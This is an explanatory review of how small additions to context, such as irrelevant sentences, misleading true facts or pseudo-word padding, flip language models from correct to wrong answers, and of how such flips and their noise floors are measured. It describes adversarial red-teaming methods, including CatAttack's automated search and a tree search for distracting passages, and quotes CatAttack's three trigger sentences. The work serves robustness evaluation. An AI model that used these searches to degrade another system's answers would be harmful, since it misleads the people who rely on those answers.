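# How small additions to context make language models abandon correct answers, and how such flips are measured

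## What counts as a flip, and how a model's answer is read

A large language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The text it is given, called the context, often includes earlier messages, background, retrieved documents and results from other software as well as a question. All of it can shift the probabilities, whether or not it is relevant to the right answer, so a model that answers a question correctly may answer it wrongly after someone adds a sentence. Researchers have designed experiments to measure how often this happens and how little added text is enough to cause it.

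*JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) records a flip on a multiple-choice question about climate ethics. The model, Jev, initially gave the correct option a probability of 0.97 and one of the wrong options 0.01. When the researchers put a single sentence about consequences for later generations before the question and changed nothing else, that wrong option rose to 0.54 and became Jev's choice. They had earlier tried two sentences on closely related themes with the same question, and neither changed Jev's choice. One, about the delayed ecological effects of present actions, lowered the correct option to 0.90 and raised the wrong one to 0.09. The other, about responsibility spread across billions of people, raised the correct option to 1.00.

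Jev is a decision model. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines a decision model as one that takes a description of a situation, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Many decision models do this in a single pass through the network, with no written reasoning. Other software can act on the probabilities directly, for instance to pick the tool that an automated assistant should use next, or to pass a doubtful case to a slower model. An ordinary language model writes free text instead, and an experimenter has to extract the answer from it.

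### Three kinds of addition

A flip is a change in a model's answer after text is added to its context. A flip is harmful if the answer goes from correct to wrong. Whether a flip counts against the model depends on how the added text affects the question.

Some additions neither change the correct answer nor argue for another. Xu, Song and colleagues require such an answer-preserving addition to fit the input naturally. It may add a new fact or shift the emphasis, as long as no other option becomes correct and the original answer stays unambiguous. A string of nonsense words also preserves the answer, but it is not natural. Because nothing in these additions gives the model a reason to change its answer, a harmful flip is an error.

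Other additions argue falsely for a different answer. A user may insist that the answer is B, or a second model may write a persuasive case for it. *Who Flips?* (2026) tests this by giving models arguments for a wrong answer on exam questions they had answered correctly. The correct answer has not changed here either, but the disagreement is evidence. If the person who says "B" is usually right and the model was unsure, a careful reasoner would move somewhat towards B. A flip can therefore have a harmful result and still be a reasonable inference, so judging it requires knowing how reliable the speaker is and how sure the model was.

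Finally, an addition can change the correct answer. In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, a buyer wants a total price below 500.84 Swedish kronor. With a shipping fee of 24.03 the total is 500.83 and the item qualifies, but with a fee of 24.05 the total is 500.85 and it does not. A model that keeps its answer when the fee changes is wrong. An experimenter who used only answer-preserving additions would give full marks to a model that ignored all new information, so experiments need both kinds of test. CheckList, a set of behavioural tests for language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, has invariance tests, which require the output to stay the same, and directional tests, which require it to change in a known way.

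It takes judgement to decide whether an addition leaves the correct answer unchanged or gives a reason to revise it. Someone trying to flip an answer will look for text that makes a wrong option more plausible, and if they go far enough, that text becomes evidence for the option. The experiment then scores a sensible revision as a failure, so a study of answer-preserving additions is only as reliable as its check that they preserve the answer.

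The counting needs some care as well. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that the usual single flip rate lumps corrections together with capitulations. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) separates them by the state of the initial answer:

- harmful flip rate = P(wrong afterwards | correct at first)
- corrective flip rate = P(correct afterwards | wrong at first)

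Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After an addition to the context, 8 of those 80 answers become wrong and 6 of the other 20 become right. Accuracy falls only from 80 to 78 per cent, but the harmful flip rate is 10 per cent (8 of 80) and the corrective flip rate is 30 per cent (6 of 20).

Such cancelling happens in practice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning, rather than adding context, and compared the verdict on the original wording with the majority verdict over all wordings. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy differed by half a percentage point between the two, but the verdict differed on 16.5 per cent of the questions.

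A stricter count includes only targeted flips, in which the model switches to one wrong option that the experimenter chose in advance. Xu, Song and colleagues use this count, choosing the wrong option to which the model initially assigns the highest probability.

### Reading the answer

All these rates assume that a model has an answer we can read before and after adding to the context. The three common ways of reading it can give different results.

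The simplest way to read a model's answer is to take one reply. A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At any temperature above zero, the model has some chance of answering each question correctly and some chance of answering it incorrectly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that this matters especially for reasoning models, which write out many steps before the final answer and usually work best with some randomness. Evaluators therefore repeat small tests. For example, as of autumn 2025, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ran a 30-problem mathematics test ten times.

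A single reply is a somewhat unstable measure of a model's answer even at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable token. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The main cause is batching, in which a server processes several requests together. The grouping can slightly alter the rounding in the arithmetic, which is sometimes enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. When 64 requests ran at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two runs, compared with 4 when requests ran one at a time.

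One can instead collect many replies and take the most frequent answer. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time on a question, a single reply is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of three about 2.8 per cent and a majority of five about 0.9 per cent. The gain shrinks as the model's accuracy on a question approaches 50 per cent. If the model is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of five is still wrong in 41 per cent of cases. Majority answers can also miss large effects, since an addition that lowers the chance of a correct reply from 95 to 60 per cent will usually leave the majority answer unchanged.

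The third way is to read the probabilities of the options themselves. Sampling yields frequencies, as *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) puts it, whereas scoring the candidate answers yields the probabilities. This makes movement visible before any flip occurs. In the climate-ethics case, the sentence on delayed ecological effects took the wrong option from 0.01 to 0.09, which looks negligible beside a rise to 0.54. A better scale here is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability that it is not the answer:

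log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On that scale, the wrong option started at −4.6. The unsuccessful sentence raised it to −2.3 and the successful one raised it to 0.2, so the unsuccessful sentence moved it nearly half as far. Twenty sampled replies would have given only weak evidence of this shift, because an option with probability 0.09 appears about twice in twenty replies.

Option probabilities can mislead because they exist even when the model is about to write something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a multiple-choice item in a prompt and asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On one item, Qwen3-4B put practically all its probability on the letter A because it was about to answer the quoted item. The five permitted numbers shared roughly five parts in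 a trillion. The standard procedure rescales those five probabilities to sum to one, which produces a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts separated the readers' right answers from their wrong ones no better than chance. They improved when the researchers began the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about".

A related mistake comes from reading only the first token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which a scorer that stops at the first token records as A. For many models, token probabilities are also unavailable. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, lists Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning models among those that did not provide them. Even if a reasoning model's probabilities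 were available, reading only the first token would skip the written steps that lead to its answer.

A decision model avoids the formatting problems because the options are its only output, but its probabilities may still differ widely from how often it is right. For the other models, no way of reading the answer is best for every purpose, and a flip rate measured from single replies is not directly comparable with one measured from option probabilities.

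### Flips with nothing added

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly with probability 0.9, independently on every attempt. An experimenter asks all the questions twice and adds nothing the second time. The model gets about 900 right in the first round and about 90 of those wrong in the second. The harmful flip rate is calculated only on the initially correct items, so it is about 10 per cent even though nothing was added. This apparent harm is an artefact of the selection, which leaves out the 100 or so questions that the model first got wrong. It gets about 90 of those right in the second round, so overall accuracy is about 90 per cent both times.

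This 10 per cent is the noise floor, the amount of apparent change that repetition alone produces. It does not follow from accuracy alone. If p is the chance of a correct answer on a given item, the expected floor is

mean of p(1 − p), divided by mean of p

With p = 0.9 on every item, this gives 0.09 / 0.9, or 10 per cent. If the model is certain to be right on half the items and has a 0.8 chance of being right on each of the rest, its accuracy is still 90 per cent, but the floor is 8.9 per cent. If it always gets the same 900 items right and the same 100 wrong, the floor is zero. When attempts are independent, the floor cannot exceed one minus the accuracy, but finding its actual value requires asking the model the same questions again.

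Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, show how large the effect can be in published data. They reanalysed a benchmark in which coding agents attempt tasks with and without "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can load into its context. Each combination of task and system had at most three runs with skills and three without. Zhang and Long selected the combinations that scored at least 0.8 without skills. On the runs used for this selection, skills seemed to lower scores by 16.1 percentage points. On runs they had held back from the selection, the drop was 0.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

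Some of the apparent harm was real, though much smaller than it first seemed. When Zhang and Long instead selected the combinations in which skills had appeared to hurt, the average loss fell from 56.2 points to 9.9 on the held-back runs, but this time the interval excluded zero.

There are two main defences. One is to choose the initially correct items using one set of replies and measure flips on another, as Zhang and Long did. The other is to run a matched control, a comparison that differs only in lacking the content under test. The simplest control is to repeat the original question and count the changed answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changes the answers of closed models (those available only through a company's service) about as often as repeating the question with the options in the same order. Shuffling clearly causes more changes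 than repetition for only one model, gpt-6-luna. Without the repeats, all of the changes after shuffling would have looked like sensitivity to order.

### The smallest addition

A decision pivot is the smallest added context found to turn a model's initially correct answer into a wrong one. "Smallest" can mean two things here, which are easy to confuse.

In the stronger sense, it means the addition with the fewest words that causes the flip, whatever its content. In the weaker sense, it means an irreducible addition, one that stops causing the flip if any part is removed. The shortest addition is always irreducible, because if a part could be removed without losing the flip, the remaining text would be shorter and still work. But an irreducible addition may not be the shortest. A thirty-word sentence may need every word to cause the flip, even though a different six-word sentence would also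 cause it.

Irreducibility is fairly easy to test by deleting each part of the addition in turn and asking the question again. Removing only one part at a time leaves the test incomplete, because the effects of two phrases can depend on each other. Either phrase may make up for the other's absence, or the two may matter only as a pair, so that a flip survives deleting both but not deleting just one. A deletion can also break the grammar or change the correct answer, in which case the shorter version is not an admissible addition.

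A search that finds a flip gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest addition that works. If it finds a flip with 28 words, the shortest addition has at most 28 words, but a shorter one may exist among the texts the search never tried. No search can try them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 sequences of ten words.

Xu, Song and colleagues select a compact addition for each item from the successful ones they tested. They do not trim it or present it as the smallest that would work. Testing more additions also produced more flips. They found a targeted flip for 40.4 per cent of the items that Jev initially answered correctly after testing 16 additions per item, and for 61.4 per cent after testing 64. A statement that an item has no decision pivot should therefore be read as meaning that none was found among the additions tested.

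Searching also makes the noise problem worse. Suppose the model that is right 90 per cent of the time is tested with 64 additions that have no effect. The probability of at least one wrong reply is 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9 per cent, so a search that stops at the first wrong reply will "succeed" on almost every item. The remedy is to test the successful addition again. Xu, Song and colleagues resubmitted 100 successful cases to Jev ten times each, and in 97 of them the addition chosen beforehand produced the same wrong choice at least eight times, so most of those flips were not due to chance.

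The term "decision pivot" has other uses. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, use it for a minimal, checkable point, such as a key fact or inference, that every correct line of reasoning on a question must pass through. They have a model produce several lines of reasoning, rewrite the successful ones into a short version that focuses on the shared points, and train the model to prefer that version. Their pivots are steps towards the right answer, unlike an added sentence that flips the model away from it. In the benchmark DecisionPivot, a pivot is a detail, like the shipping fee, that should alter the answer when it changes.

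## An irrelevant sentence added to a problem

The simplest addition that leaves the correct answer unchanged is an irrelevant sentence. Researchers first tested such sentences on software that picks out answers from a passage, several years before chatbots were widely used.

### From reading passages to school arithmetic

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each Wikipedia passage in a question-answering test. The sentence resembled the question but was about something else. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gave the answer, John Elway. With an added sentence saying that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", one system answered Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published systems, the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer,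 fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

In 2020, CheckList turned such checks into a template for testing any language software. In one of its invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues added random web links and user names to tweets. These additions changed 7 to 25 per cent of the verdicts on whether a tweet was positive or negative, depending on the system.

This kind of test is still in use. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) provides 68 small text changes that can be applied one at a time. Swapping easily confused words altered about fifty answers per model but left every model's average accuracy almost unchanged. Tran also had a separate language model judge whether each change preserved the meaning. The changes meant for robustness tests were judged to do so in only 67 per cent of cases on average, partly because some add a persona or an emotional plea.

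Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the method to large language models in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They inserted one sentence into school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and the added sentence gives Maria's monthly rent as $10. Lucy's balance is $76 either way. The researchers varied whether the sentence fitted the topic, shared a name with the problem and contained a number similar in size to the others. Of the problems that the models solved with standard prompts, they solved no more than 18 per cent correctly in all versions with an added sentence. This measure is strict because one error among many versions is enough to fail a problem. Accuracy averaged over all versions fell less steeply.

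In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant details about the things the problem asks about. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model was less accurate on GSM-NoOp, a whole set of such problems, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy dropped by more than 65 per cent. Ordinary variation is too small to explain these drops. Gemma2-9B's accuracy varied by a little over 12 points between versions of the test that differed only in names and numbers.

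Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, so a word such as "discount" led them to multiply whether or not the problem required it. Later work on models' internal computation fits part of this account. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, divide the process into recognising the type of problem, planning the operations, assigning numbers to them and calculating. They trace the failures caused by an irrelevant clause to the planning stage. The kiwi replies appear to fail there too, since their arithmetic is correct and the only error is an unnecessary subtraction.

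### CatAttack

These arithmetic experiments tailored the added text to each problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked instead for sentences that would mislead a model on any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, targets reasoning models.

Because reasoning models are slow and expensive to run, the researchers used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, to search for text that would cause wrong answers. They began with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong. For each of the remaining 1,618, GPT-4o proposed text to put before or after the problem, V3 answered, and a third model checked the answer. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o revised the text and tried again, up to 20 times. V3 ended up answering 574 of the 1,618 problems wrongly, or 35 per cent.

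Chance alone could produce a rate like that. If V3 had a 2 per cent chance of error on every attempt, regardless of the text, it would fail at least once in 20 attempts on about a third of the problems.

The researchers then gave the 574 modified problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family, and it answered 114 of them wrongly. They checked these by hand and found that only about 60 per cent still had their original meaning. In about 80 per cent of those, R1's answer really was wrong. That leaves roughly 55 genuine errors. From the successful modifications, the researchers picked three sentences that do not depend on the problem:

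- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The question about 175 is not irrelevant in the way the other two are, because it proposes an answer.

For the main test, the researchers appended each sentence to 225 new problems. The baseline was each model's error rate when it ran repeatedly on the unmodified problems, which was 1.5 per cent for R1. The table gives the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of that baseline, assuming that the paper lists its results in the same order as its examples. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's output.

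| Model | Saving advice | Cat fact | "Around 175" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's abstract, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But in these results it did not change R1's error rate, and it raised the smaller model's errors by about a quarter.

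The abstract also reports a threefold increase in errors, which comes from the last column. That column counts a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer, and R1 failed 4.5 per cent of problems by this count. But this gave each problem three chances to fail, whereas the baseline appears to be the error rate of a single run. If R1 errs at random on 1.5 per cent of runs, three runs of an unmodified problem will include at least one error 4.4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.985³). For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2 per cent, and its combined failure rate was 8.0 per cent. In practice, errors tend to cluster on the hardest problems, which would lower the expected figures, so the added sentences may well have caused some errors, but the threefold increase does not measure how many. A matched control would have run each original problem three times.

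The single-sentence results avoid this difficulty but rest on very few problems. An error rate of 1.5 per cent on 225 problems is between three and four errors, and the question about 175 raised the number to about seven. One of the paper's illustrations of that question is also odd, because it shows a model changing its answer for a man's weight from 171.43 pounds to 160, which is the correct answer.

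According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a later version of the study added the sentences to 1,000 school arithmetic problems, and some models became up to 700 per cent more likely to answer wrongly. That is eight times the baseline error rate, so a model that normally got 1 per cent of problems wrong would still get only 8 per cent wrong. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) made some models more robust, but sentences absent from that training still caused failures.

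The added sentences also seemed to lengthen replies. Rajeev and colleagues found that replies were more than twice as long as those to the original problem in 6.0 per cent of cases for OpenAI's o3-mini, 9.9 per cent for o1, 16.2 per cent for R1 and 32.5 per cent for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 15.3 per cent of replies were more than four times as long. Some of the lengthening may be chance, because reply length also varies when a model answers the same problem twice, and the paper does not report how often that alone more than doubles the length.

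In one geometry problem, R1 originally found the correct length, 61, in 2,346 tokens. After the researchers added the question about 175, it wrote 16,420 tokens, made an error that led to a contradiction, and then settled on 175 explicitly because the problem "suggests" that answer.

### More distractors, and better ones

Tests that add only one sentence cannot show whether adding more would do more harm, or whether hard problems are more vulnerable than easy ones. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that separates these two factors. The researchers generate each arithmetic problem from a graph that records which quantities depend on which others, and they add distractors, which are quantities that the answer does not depend on. They can therefore change the number of distractors while keeping the number of solution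 steps fixed, or the reverse.

Errors increased with the number of distractors, and increased faster on problems that needed more steps. The distractors affected both what the models chose to calculate and how accurately they calculated it. Training on problems with many distractors made models more robust, including on problems unlike those in training.

Whereas CatAttack uses general-purpose sentences, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) search for a distracting passage for each question. They argue in *Adaptive Distraction* that fixed templates have limited effect on newer models. Their tree search starts with several candidate additions, tests how the model responds to each, and extends the more promising ones, leaving the question and the correct answer unchanged. On four benchmarks, the resulting additions cut the performance of mainstream models by more than 45 per cent on average. Further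 training helped considerably against these additions, but rewording the prompt helped little.

This percentage is not comparable with the error rates for the cat fact. A test of one fixed sentence estimates how often that sentence causes an error, whereas a search estimates how many questions have at least one addition that causes an error. The search figure will usually be higher. The fixed-sentence figure is more informative about stray text in ordinary use, while the search figure matters more if an attacker can try many additions, provided that each successful one leaves the correct answer unchanged. Researchers have since used the same kind of search to look for ordinary background details that cause errors.

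### True statements that mislead

Some of the most effective distractors are facts on the right topic that answer a slightly different question. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, and paired each with such a fact, which they call a hint. One question is which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland. The hint is a true statement that in 1931 he married a German student, who was his second wife. Each question also has an explanation that includes the correct answer.

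Two annotators checked every item against Wikipedia and replaced hints that were not misleading enough. The researchers then tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 at temperature zero, telling them to reply with only an option number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English for five models.

| Model | Nothing added | Hint | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 58.3 | 24.5 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
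| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 26.4 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 98.5 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 46.7 | 21.9 | 97.8 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 15.5 | 92.9 | 57.3 |

With the hint alone, all five models scored about the same as random guessing among four options, or worse. Shafiei and colleagues report accuracy over all questions, not a harmful flip rate, but their figures give a lower bound for that rate. Claude's accuracy fell by 33.8 points from 58.3 per cent, so at least 58 per cent of its initially correct answers became wrong. The figures for GPT-4o are less reliable. Its English scores with a hint and its Farsi scores without a hint are identical to two decimal places, so one pair is probably a copying error.

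Much of this effect could come from ignorance. The models did not know the answers to about half the questions, and the prompt introduced the hint as "Here is a piece of information". A person who knew nothing about Jamalzadeh would probably choose Germany too. The researchers had also asked the models, separately, whether each hint was true. On average, adding an English hint changed the answer in 38 per cent of cases where the model had judged the hint true and in 50 per cent where it had been uncertain, as one would expect if the models relied more on hints when they knew less.

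The last column of the table is a better test of distraction because the explanation gives the model the answer. Any errors there can't be explained by the model not knowing the answer and guessing from the hint. When the hint was added to the explanation, Claude lost almost nothing, DeepSeek V3 lost 17 points, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.

### The assumption that every fact is relevant

More generally, people usually mention things for a reason, and the philosopher H. P. Grice listed relevance among the norms that speakers expect one another to follow. School problems in particular rarely contain unused numbers. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis may therefore be reasoning correctly from a wrong guess about what the questioner wanted.

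*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation in March 2026. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the new study had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 similar clauses. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that passed describes a discount for buying 50 or more items, in a problem about a smaller order. In a clause that failed, three of a player's baskets were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the total.

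The study reproduced the large drops of 2024 with the unscreened clauses. With the 117 screened clauses, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's accuracy had fallen from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent in the original study. Because the new study used the version of GPT-4o that was current at that time, improvement in the model cannot explain the difference, and many of the original clauses may have been ambiguous as well.

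The screening also has weaknesses. A sample of 117 is too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Opus also screened the clauses and passed 36 per cent of them, while GPT-5.5 passed 12 per cent, and the two agreed only weakly. A model that would itself subtract the small kiwis might also label that clause ambiguous, which would remove the items that models get wrong. The assumption of relevance does not excuse every error, either. It explains why a reader would look for a use for the clause about small kiwis, but the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and that includes the small ones.

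Even so, the 2024 figures no longer describe good models. Claude Opus 4.6 loses at most about two points when a clearly irrelevant clause is added to a school arithmetic problem. The CatAttack results likewise apply to reasoning models from around early 2025 and should not be used to estimate how current ones perform.

Several designs weaken the objection by giving the model a reason to expect irrelevant facts. Shi and colleagues told models that they could ignore irrelevant information, which helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems before the question, each with a clause that the solution did not use. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Yang and colleagues used problems that can contain many unused quantities, which makes it less plausible that all of them matter.

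Another way to meet the objection is to add an irrelevant sentence. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, do this with small open models trained only to continue text. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", they measure the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which the model computes its probability. Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers this score by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich, which lowers it by 2.6. If the other scores stayed the same, a fall of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth of what they were.

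Kukreja and colleagues trace part of the loss to a few attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. When a problem includes an irrelevant sentence, these heads attend partly to it and pass on less of the question's support for the correct answer. Blocking about ten heads per model, roughly 1 per cent of the total, from reading the added sentence restored an average of 57 per cent of the lost accuracy across four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of useful context. In these models, irrelevant text can weaken a correct answer even if it suggests no other answer and contains nothing to calculate with.

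## Meaningless text placed before a question

A sentence about computers is irrelevant to a question about the capital of Germany, but a model may still be responding to its meaning. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested meaningless text by putting long runs of invented words before exam questions. They generated random strings of three to eight lowercase letters, removed any that were more than very rare in English, and kept 10,000. One of their contexts begins "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa".

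Such pseudo-words give the cleanest test of whether added text can change an answer merely by being there. They state no fact, so nobody has to judge whether they leave the correct answer unchanged. A model can't treat them as a hint or work them into a calculation, as it can with five small kiwis. They also share almost no wording with the question or its options. Ordinary irrelevant text can favour an option just by containing one of its words, because models tend to raise the probability of tokens already in the context.

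Hardly anyone sends a model pages of gibberish, so Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with more natural text.

### The design and the two measures

The questions came from four datasets. MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, are multiple-choice. Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions, and SimpleQA Verified, which has short factual ones, require free-text answers. The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others.

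The experiment used ten contexts of 10,000 tokens, or about 21,000 characters, each sent as a separate message just before the question. Every model answered every question 20 times with nothing added and twice after each of the ten contexts, so each condition had 20 replies per question. The temperature was 1.0. In the main test the models did no reasoning before replying, or as little as their settings allowed, and the prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation. A smaller model, gpt-5.4-mini, graded the replies.

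Let s(i,0) be a model's chance of answering question i correctly with nothing added, and s(i,j) its chance after context j. The average change on that question over the M = 10 contexts is

Δ(i) = [s(i,1) + … + s(i,M)] / M − s(i,0)

From these changes, Zhang and colleagues compute two measures over the N questions:

- Instability = [|Δ(1)| + … + |Δ(N)|] / N
- Worst-tail Degradation = −(mean of Δ(i) over the tenth of questions with the lowest Δ(i))

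Suppose the pseudo-words lower the chance of a correct answer from 100 to 40 per cent on one of ten questions, raise it from 20 to 80 per cent on another, and do not change it on the other eight. Average accuracy stays the same, but Instability is 12 points. Worst-tail Degradation is 60 points, because the worst tenth is the one question where the chance fell by 60 points.

Both measures record changes in probability, so they detect drops too small to change the majority answer. But they average over contexts before comparing, so if one string of gibberish helps on a question and another hurts, the two effects cancel. The result is the average effect of placing this kind of text before the question, which reveals little about any particular string.

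### How much change to expect from nothing

An experimenter can't observe the chances s(i,0) and s(i,j) directly and must estimate each from the share of correct replies among 20, which varies by luck. Taking absolute values makes this random variation look like instability, much as asking the same questions twice with nothing added produced a harmful flip rate of 10 per cent.

If a model gets a question right half the time, whatever text comes before it, the share of correct replies among 20 has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125. The difference between two such shares has twice that variance, 0.025, which gives a standard deviation of 0.158. A normally distributed quantity with mean zero has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the expected absolute difference is about 12.6 percentage points even when the added text has no effect. The exact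 binomial figure is 12.5 points. It falls to 7.3 points for a question that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time, and to zero for one that it always gets right.

Chance affects Worst-tail Degradation more, because this measure selects the questions whose scores happened to fall most. If the model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the worst tenth would appear to lose about 28 points.

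Real benchmarks contain many questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so the floor is lower than this and the researchers have to estimate it for each model. They used a bootstrap, which means drawing repeatedly from the data already collected. From the 20 replies to a question with nothing added, they drew one simulated baseline and ten simulated context groups, so any difference between them was due to chance. They computed both measures on the simulated data, repeated the process 1,000 times, and used the average of each measure as its floor, which they subtracted from the observed value. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, observed Instability was 4.6 points and the floor was 2.2, which leaves 2.4. Observed Worst-tail Degradation was 20.6 points and the floor was 10.6, which leaves 10.0, so about half of each observed value was noise.

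Subtraction is a rough correction that can leave the estimated loss too high or too low. If all 20 replies to a question were correct, every imitation group is perfect too, and the estimated noise is zero. But a model with a 97 per cent chance of being right gets 20 out of 20 more often than not, so the floor is too low for such questions. Conversely, if accuracy on a question truly falls by 50 points, the measured loss will average about 50 with or without noise, so subtracting a floor removes some of the real effect.

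Zhang and colleagues also ran a split-sample check on the worst tail, as Zhang and Long did in their reanalysis of coding skills. They used a random half of the replies in each condition to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss on those questions, then averaged the results over 200 such splits. This method gave a larger loss than subtraction did in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, and the confidence interval excluded zero in all 32. The worst-tail losses are therefore real, and the subtracted figures tend to understate them.

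Some studies of small changes cannot separate the effect of the change from run-to-run noise. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *Brittlebench* that typos, extra spaces and reworded prompts account for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers are correct. They ran each version of a prompt only once, so they describe the prompt's share as an upper bound. How far such a bound overstates the prompt's effect depends on the setting. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that repeating a run at temperature zero changed the outcome on only 0.7 to 2.7 per cent of tool-use tasks, and that rewording had a much larger effect. By contrast, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports an effect of 11.4 per cent from changing the example pictures shown to gpt-5.5, and 9.1 per cent from run-to-run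 noise.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

The table gives results on MMLU-Pro for six of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested. All figures are percentages or percentage points. The noise floor has been subtracted from instability and from the first worst-tail figure.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing added | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail loss | Worst-tail loss, split-sample |
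|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 51.8 |

Across all four datasets, average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for gpt-5.5 and 2.1 points for gpt-5.4. The average accuracy of gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro did not change, but on the 50 questions out of 500 that degraded most, the chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 points. Such changes are concentrated in a minority of questions, with the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together accounting for 88.3 per cent of the total absolute change.

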